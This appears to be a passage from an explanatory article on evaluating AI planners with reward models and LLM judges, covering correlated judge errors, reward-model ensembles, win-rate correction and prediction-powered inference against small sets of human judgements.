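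*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families, mostly on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, so label noise is less of a problem than with one label per question. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges on the main dataset and 2.0 on preference pairs from RewardBench. On those pairs, the majority vote was right 92.7 per cent of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5 per cent of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right 99.5 per cent of the time.

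Difficult items explain only part of the shortfall. Kohli grouped the items in the main dataset by how much people disagreed about them and estimated each judge's errors within each group. Differences between groups explained about 7 per cent of the shortfall with three groups and 13.5 per cent with ten.

Voting can fail in specialised subjects too. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions.

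Choosing models from different families gives limited protection against shared errors. On Kohli's main dataset, the error correlation was only 0.05 higher within families than between them, and the three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation 0.19 higher within families on one dataset but 0.08 lower on another. A table with columns for Llama, Gemma and Qwen therefore has some variety, but how independent the models' errors are has to be measured on the task itself.

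### Shared data and shared labels

Many reward models learn from the same preference pairs, which makes them dependent on each other in a way that general language models aren't. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models based on Llama and Gemma. At least five were trained on a version of Skywork's preference pairs, and a sixth, ArmoRM, supplied most of the labels for those pairs. If ArmoRM overrated a certain kind of answer, that error could reappear in several models with different names and base models.

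*RightDiff* (2026) describes a generative reward model trained on the same 80,000 Skywork pairs, together with three other datasets. Its developers had a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters evaluate each pair, and kept only the pairs where its preference matched the existing label. This removes some bad labels, but it also removes human choices that Qwen disagreed with and keeps any mistakes that Qwen shares with the original labeller. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs will probably agree with Qwen more often than one trained on the unfiltered pairs, whether or not it agrees more with people.

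According to *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), preference labels are often based on LLM judges. Two datasets that share no pairs can therefore still pass on the same preferences if the same language model labelled both.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored public preference datasets with a reward model trained on several such datasets, then compared the distribution of margins with those from other reward models. The distributions had similar shapes, which the paper took as a sign that choosing another model would not have fundamentally changed the outcome. The outcome may be robust to the choice of model, but two models can produce histograms of the same shape while disagreeing about individual pairs, and even agreement on every pair would not show that the labels were correct.

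It is difficult to separate the influence of training data from that of the base model using public reward models. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found that an older reward model, UltraRM-13B, disagreed with a Qwen-based Skywork model about 10 per cent more than with a Llama-based one. The paper points to differences in training data and annotators' preferences, but the two Skywork models also have different base models. *RewardBench 2* could separate the two influences because its developers trained the reward models themselves. Reward models trained on Tulu data favoured answers by Tulu models more than reward models trained on Skywork data did. When the researchers separated the reward models by training data, the models still tended to favour output from their own base model.

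### Values inherited from the base model

The most detailed evidence about base models comes from Christian and colleagues. They had reward models score many single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The words came from dictionaries that psychologists compiled to study values, including one that distinguishes *agency* (individual goals, as in "success" and "freedom") from *communion* (relationships with others, as in "love" and "friends").

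The six Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher as answers to the positive questions than the four Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. The differences were moderate, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the values) between 0.40 and 0.43. If the values are normally distributed, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61 or 62 per cent of the time, so the two groups overlap a good deal.

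The ten models also differed in size and training data, so Christian and colleagues trained new ones from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings and the same preference pairs, and saved them every 1,000 steps. With Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early on and stabilised about a third of the way through training, but never closed. With a different dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words, even before instruction tuning, so the reward models had probably inherited it.

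Two further results bear directly on the models in the planning paper. Gemma- and Llama-based reward models in the GRM series, which includes GRM-Gemma2-2B, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. The GRM training method may preserve the base model's values along with its ability to generate text, although Christian and colleagues did not test this separately. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap from the Llama-based one remained at the largest amount of data they tried.

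Suppose one Lisbon plan emphasises seeing as many sights as possible alone, and the other has long meals with friends. If the tendencies carry over to plans, a Gemma-based and a Qwen-based model might both score the meals higher while a Llama-based one favours the sights. The 2–1 majority would then reflect the choice of base models as much as the traveller's wishes. This is an extrapolation from one-word answers, and nobody seems to have tested it on plans. Using a variety of base models is useful because different biases can cancel out or cause disagreement, but it isn't sufficient, because a bias that all the base models share makes them agree.

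### Reward-model ensembles

Researchers training language models faced the same problem earlier. They wanted a score harder to exploit than a single reward model's, so they tried *ensembles*, which combine the scores of several reward models into one. Two studies from 2023 reached different conclusions about how well this works.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed. The seed determined the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the training data. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

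score = mean − λ × variance

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the five models give one Lisbon plan scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 5.0, and all give another plan 2.3. The first plan has the higher mean, 2.6, only because one model rates it far higher than the others do. Its minimum is 1.9, and with λ = 0.5 its penalised score is 1.88, so both cautious methods rank the second plan higher.

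Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues treated a larger reward model as the true measure of quality. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, neither cautious method led to over-optimisation, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Averaging the reward models' scores did lead to over-optimisation with the noisy labels. The larger model's final scores were about 30 per cent higher for ensembles than for single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75 per cent higher with noisy ones. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. They concluded that cautious use of ensembles practically eliminates over-optimisation.

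*Helping or Herding?* tested 25 reward models, five built from each of five copies of a language model pretrained from scratch with different seeds. All 25 had similar accuracy on familiar data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, and tended to overrate one another's choices. On a summarisation task, responses chosen by a single reward model beat the original system's in 85.3 per cent of comparisons. The figure was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90 per cent for an ensemble from different runs.

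Even in the more varied ensembles, the models shared weaknesses. About 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in one human preference dataset were lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the outputs were lists for three of the five reward models and for the ensemble. On another task, summaries doubled in length. Penalising disagreement can't prevent this, because the models agree. If all five models in the example above had mistakenly given the first plan a 5.0, its variance would have been zero and it would have won under every method.

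The researchers' explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well for examples near the boundary between good and bad responses, but not for examples far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. This could happen with plans, which are rare in preference data. The two studies also used different measures of success. Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model, so if it overrated lists, their experiment would have counted an increase in lists as an improvement. The later study examined the outputs themselves and found habits that the scores had not revealed.

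Three public reward models with different base models should vary more than five copies of one model that differ only in their seeds. That is a reason to prefer them to a single model, but all three can still give a plan a high score because it has headings.

### What disagreement is good for

Disagreement between reward models is easier to interpret than agreement, because when two models choose different plans, at least one must be wrong about which plan people prefer. Researchers can therefore use disagreements to decide which plans to show people first.

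Kohli's results show that agreement between judges can be a useful sign of accuracy. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, and they were right on 90.9 per cent of those. The majority was right on 63.1 per cent of the other 681. If people had checked every item on which the judges disagreed, they would have reviewed 68 per cent of the items and found about 90 per cent of the majority's errors.

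The benefit of using several reward models shrinks as their errors become more correlated. Suppose three models, each 65 per cent accurate, compare 500 pairs of plans, and people review every pair on which the models disagree.

| Per 500 pairs of plans | Independent errors | One shared draw on half the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs sent for review | 341 | 171 |
| Majority's errors among them | 119 | 60 |
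| Errors left in unanimous verdicts | 21 | 98 |

Reviewing the pairs on which the models disagree finds 85 per cent of the majority's errors when the models' errors are independent. When the models share errors, it finds 38 per cent while covering 34 per cent of the pairs, which is hardly better than choosing pairs at random. Some unanimous verdicts therefore need checking too, because an error that all the models make produces no disagreement.

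Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, reached a similar conclusion about repeated answers from a single language model. Across 265,000 answers to difficult science and maths questions, the majority answer was more likely to be correct when more answers agreed, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. When at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question were the same, the majority answer was still wrong 48 per cent of the time. Ding recommends using agreement to decide where more computation is worthwhile, but not as the only measure of confidence.

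When reward models disagree about which plan is better, the disagreement is more likely to reveal a real difference between the models if each one's margin is large relative to its usual margins. Chance in training can reverse a small margin, and small margins may mean only that the plans are about equally good. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward heads on the same data and the same frozen Gemma model, and their scores for identical responses still varied substantially, though part of that variation may come from the arbitrary constant in each model's scores.

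Disagreement between reward models can also be a sign of over-optimisation. In *Helping or Herding?*, the models' rankings of responses diverged as reinforcement learning progressed, especially between models from different pretraining runs. A developer who selects plans by score could watch for the same divergence as the number of candidates grows. Rising disagreement would be a reason to stop and inspect the plans, although stable agreement would not show that they were still improving.

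Which models agree matters as well as how many, because similar models can outvote the rest. Hossain and colleagues examined 319 pairs on which the majority of their ten judges was wrong. Removing one group of judges with correlated errors made the majority right on 104 of them. If two reward models trained on Skywork's pairs outvote a third trained on other data, the result may be closer to a tie.

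Recognising the patterns below requires at least two models from each family and models of several sizes trained on the same data, so the planning paper's three models are not enough.

| Pattern | What a researcher may conclude | Other explanations to check |
|---|---|---|
| All models agree | The result doesn't depend on which of these models one uses. It is evidence about preference only as far as the models are accurate on similar plans and their errors differ. | Shared training pairs, labels from the same language model, or a common liking for length, format or confident wording |
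| Split by family | The preference depends on the base model or something that varies with it, so the scores don't settle which plan people prefer. | Inherited values, a planner built on one of the base models, or different preference data |
| Split by size | Something that changes with size affects the choice. The larger models deserve more weight only if they match people better on similar plans. | Different versions of the base model, long plans that the smaller models handle badly, or errors that the larger models share |
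| Split with no clear pattern | The models can't separate the plans reliably, so these pairs are good candidates for human review. | Plans of nearly equal quality, people who want different things, or chance in training |

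## How to check the scores against a small set of human judgements

Measuring how often reward models match people on a particular set of plans requires human choices, even when many of the models agree with each other. A few hundred pairs of plans judged by people are enough to identify a model that does little better than guessing.

### Collecting the judgements

A researcher comparing planners A and B could proceed as follows:

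1. List all the pairs of plans that the win rate covers and draw about 350 at random, each from a different task.
2. Show each pair to at least three people who resemble the intended users. Hide the planners' names and the scores, and put the two plans in random order.
3. Ask which plan they would choose, and use the majority's choice as the label.
4. Calculate how often each reward model scores that plan higher, first over all the pairs, then separately for those where people preferred A's plan and those where they preferred B's.
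5. Report these accuracies and their confidence intervals beside the win rates, with the number of judges and the question they answered.

The sample of pairs that people judge has to be random. A sample of only the pairs on which the reward models disagree would misrepresent the models' accuracy, though those pairs are good ones for people to review.

Step 2 uses several people because single votes are noisy. If 73 per cent of people prefer one plan over the other in each pair, the majority of three votes matches the overall preference 82 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a single vote.

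The number of pairs follows from the standard error of a proportion. To measure an accuracy a to within d at 95 per cent confidence, the researcher needs

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / d²

With an accuracy of a = 0.65 and a margin of d = 0.05, the number of pairs needed is 3.84 × 0.2275 / 0.0025, or about 350. A margin of three points would take about 970 pairs, while 100 pairs give a margin of about nine points. Comparisons between reward models also have a margin of error. If two models choose differently on 23 per cent of the 350 pairs, the margin on the difference between their accuracies is about five points, so accuracies of 65 and 62 per cent would not show which model is better.

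### Correcting a win rate

A reward model's mistakes usually pull the win rate towards 50 per cent. Let h be the share of tasks on which people prefer A's plan. The model chooses A's plan either correctly, when people prefer it, or by mistake, when they prefer B's. If its accuracy is a in both cases, A's observed win rate is

w = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

and solving for h gives

h = (w − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

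At an accuracy of 65 per cent, the correction turns an observed win rate of 52 per cent into 56.7 per cent (0.17 / 0.30) and one of 60 per cent into 83.3 per cent. It leaves a win rate of 50 per cent unchanged, so for any model better than chance it can change the size of a lead but cannot reverse it.

Dividing by 0.30 also makes the sampling error 3.3 times as large. With 500 tasks, an observed 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 points, which becomes 14 after the correction. Uncertainty about the accuracy adds further error. If the true accuracy is 70 per cent, the corrected figure is 75 per cent, and if the true accuracy is 60 per cent, it is 100 per cent.

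The formula assumes that the reward model is equally accurate whichever plan people prefer. This assumption fails if the model favours longer plans. Suppose planner A writes longer plans than planner B, and the model is right on 80 per cent of the tasks where people prefer A's plan but only 50 per cent of those where they prefer B's. If people prefer each planner on half of the tasks, the model's overall accuracy is 65 per cent, and A's observed win rate is also 65 per cent. The formula then corrects A's win rate to 100 per cent, when the true rate is 50 per cent.

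Using the two accuracies separately fixes the problem. If s is the accuracy when people prefer A's plan and t is the accuracy when they prefer B's,

h = (w − (1 − t)) / (s + t − 1)

which gives 0.15 / 0.30, or the correct 50 per cent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula, which comes from research on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to the win rates of six chatbots, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. It reduced the bias for all six, and the 95 per cent intervals contained the human win rate at least 95 per cent of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

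### Prediction-powered inference

The 350 judged pairs already provide a human win rate, with a margin of about five points. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from that figure and uses the reward model's choices on the remaining pairs to make it more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed the method to give valid intervals without any assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions. The later *PPI++* (2023) added a weight, λ, that adapts to how good the predictions are. For a win rate, the estimator is

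estimate = human win rate on judged pairs + λ × (model's win rate on the other pairs − model's win rate on judged pairs)

If the judged pairs are a random sample, the model's two win rates are equal on average, even if the model is biased towards A. The term in brackets therefore adds no bias. It adjusts for chance differences between the sample and the other pairs. If the model gives A a lower win rate in the judged pairs than elsewhere, the sample probably contains unusually weak plans by A.

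In this invented example, people have judged 350 of 5,350 pairs:

| 350 judged pairs | Model chooses A | Model chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 139 | 71 |
| People prefer B | 51 | 89 |

People prefer A's plan in 210 of the 350 pairs they judged, or 60 per cent. The model chooses A's plan in 190 of those pairs, or 54.3 per cent, and in 57 per cent of the other 5,000 pairs, which people did not judge. The estimate adds λ times the difference between the model's two percentages to the human percentage. The best λ is the covariance between the human and model choices, divided by the variance of the model's choices and by 1 + 350/5,000. That is about 0.27 here, so the estimate is 60 + 0.27 × (57 − 54.3), or 60.7 per cent.

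The same data give quite different answers under the other methods:

| Method | A's win rate (%) | Approximate 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone, 5,000 pairs | 57 | 1.4 |
| Corrected, assuming equal accuracy | 73 | 9 |
| Corrected with separate accuracies | 69 | 18 |
| Human choices alone, 350 pairs | 60 | 5.1 |
| Prediction-powered | 60.7 | 4.9 |

The uncorrected win rate has the smallest margin of error, but that margin does not account for the model's errors. Correcting the win rate with separate accuracies is much less precise than using the human choices alone. Lee and colleagues calculated that, when the accuracies are equal, such a correction is worthwhile only if the judge is right at least 85 per cent of the time. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition for a worthwhile correction, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

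Prediction-powered inference does slightly better than the human choices alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of human labels it saves is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic judgements. When preferences are evenly split, that correlation is 2a − 1, where a is the reward model's accuracy. A reward model with 65 per cent accuracy therefore saves about 9 per cent of the labels, and one with the 77.3 per cent accuracy that Skywork reports for its newer model on the Arena votes would save about 30 per cent. Using the margins instead of only the choices might save more, since the method doesn't need human and automatic scores to share a scale.

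The same paper tested the method on six translation datasets. The 95 per cent confidence intervals from an LLM-based metric alone contained the true difference between two systems only about 30 per cent of the time. The prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95 per cent of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. With few labels, though, the standard significance test could be overconfident.

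### Using old judgements for a new planner

Prediction-powered inference needs human judgements on pairs from the comparison being corrected. The correction with separate accuracies can in principle reuse judgements from an earlier comparison, because it stays unbiased when the human win rate changes, as long as s and t stay the same. A developer could then label one set of pairs and use it to correct the win rates of every later version of the planner.

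*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where correcting an LLM judge's scores increased the error. On a set of biology questions, the language model Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same labelled set put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and s + t − 1, the divisor in the correction, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

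These judgements were about correctness rather than preference, but the same division also magnifies errors in a corrected win rate for plans. A new planner that writes longer plans or uses more headings could change both accuracies. Fiedler recommends reporting s + t − 1 with an interval for each system, and making weaker claims when this value is low or differs between systems.

### Human votes on plans in PlannerArena

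Few studies have collected enough human choices between plans to support these calculations. Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025) did so with PlannerArena, described in *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*. Annotators watched a short video, read a goal such as making a fish curry, and chose which of two anonymous plans they would prefer to follow. Five annotators judged 550 pairs. Three of them also judged a shared set, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63.

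The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The new planner, VLWM, generates 20 plans and keeps the one that a separate critic model gives the lowest cost. The researchers also tested a version that keeps the plan with the highest cost.

| Source of the plan | Elo rating | Wins on COIN (%) | Wins on CrossTask (%) | Wins on EgoExo4D (%) |
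|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLWM, lowest cost | 1261 | 88 | 71 | 88 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 1099 | 67 | 90 | 57 |
| VLWM, highest cost | 992 | 34 | 37 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5VL (72B) | 974 | 38 | 35 | 18 |
| Dataset's reference plan | 952 | 44 | 42 | 70 |
| PerceptionLM (8B) | 721 | 33 | 27 | 15 |

The critic resembles a reward model because its training data included preference pairs, as well as valid plans and deliberately spoiled ones. The 269-point gap between the two versions of VLWM implies that people would choose the lowest-cost plan about 82 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the critic's scores relate to human preference, but the best and worst of 20 plans should be much easier to tell apart than plans by two good planners. Chen and colleagues did not measure the critic's accuracy on individual votes.

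Benchmarks built on these datasets usually score a planner on how well it matches the reference plan, but in the votes on COIN and CrossTask, the reference plans lost more often than they won. A planner could therefore raise its benchmark score by writing plans that people like less.

### A reward model trained on choices between plans

Human judgements can also train a reward model for one kind of plan. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what an agent should do after causing harm, for example by posting a file of confidential employee data in a public channel. They had 230 people with programming skills judge 1,130 pairs of recovery plans, rating each plan on eight qualities and then choosing one. People tended to choose plans they rated as fast and focused. When other ratings were equal, they were less likely to choose the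 more comprehensive plan, so a reward model that favours comprehensive plans could misjudge their preferences.

On 130 pairs that two people judged, Cohen's kappa was only 0.15. If both choices were about equally common, the two people agreed on roughly 58 per cent of pairs. Li and colleagues see this as genuine disagreement about values, such as speed against thoroughness. Validating a reward model against single votes on plans like these would make even an excellent model look poor.

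The researchers trained a small reward model, built on Qwen3-0.6B, on these choices in under half an hour on one graphics card. It then picked one of ten recovery plans for an agent to carry out in each of 50 test scenarios. For comparison, GPT-4.1 picked plans using a written rubric, and the base agent worked without a separate plan. Thirty people watched videos of the agents and chose the better recovery. A model fitted to their choices, and another fitted to an LLM judge's, gave these win rates:

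| Comparison | People (%) | LLM judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's choice beats base agent | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| Rubric's choice beats base agent | 60.7 | 75.3 |
| Reward model's choice beats rubric's choice | 56.5 | 40.2 |

People and the LLM judge agreed that both methods beat the base agent but disagreed about which of the two was better. The gap between the two methods was within the uncertainty of both evaluations. But the judge was GPT-4.1, which also picked the plans for the rubric method, and this overlap may have helped that method.

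The results show that a reward model trained on about a thousand choices can be useful, but Li and colleagues don't report its accuracy on held-out pairs. Part of the gain over the base agent may come from having a plan at all, so a plan picked at random from the ten would have been a better baseline.

### Whether the check costs too much

For a single comparison between two planners, paying people to check the scores largely defeats the purpose of a cheap substitute for human judgement. The 350 judged pairs directly measure which planner people prefer, and using a reward model with 65 per cent accuracy saves only about a tenth of the labels.

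Reward models are easier to justify when there are many comparisons. Li and colleagues paid their annotators $20 an hour. If a judgement takes three minutes, it costs $1, and three judgements on each of 350 pairs cost $1,050 before platform fees. Suppose a developer compares a dozen versions of a planner with the same baseline on 500 tasks. Having people judge all 6,000 pairs three times would cost $18,000, and each new version would add $1,500. Specialists, such as the travel experts in *TripScore*, would probably cost more.

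Scoring the remaining pairs takes very little effort, but at 65 per cent accuracy, the 3.3-fold increase in error means that the developer needs about 11 scored pairs to match the precision of one human label. Scoring is still worthwhile if the developer has enough tasks and the model's errors favour neither planner.

Those errors can change with the planner, so the developer should repeat the check when a new version of the planner writes in a different style or has been trained on the scores. A smaller sample will often be enough. Judgements on 100 new pairs would cost about $300 and would usually show whether a reward model that used to be 65 per cent accurate has fallen to chance.
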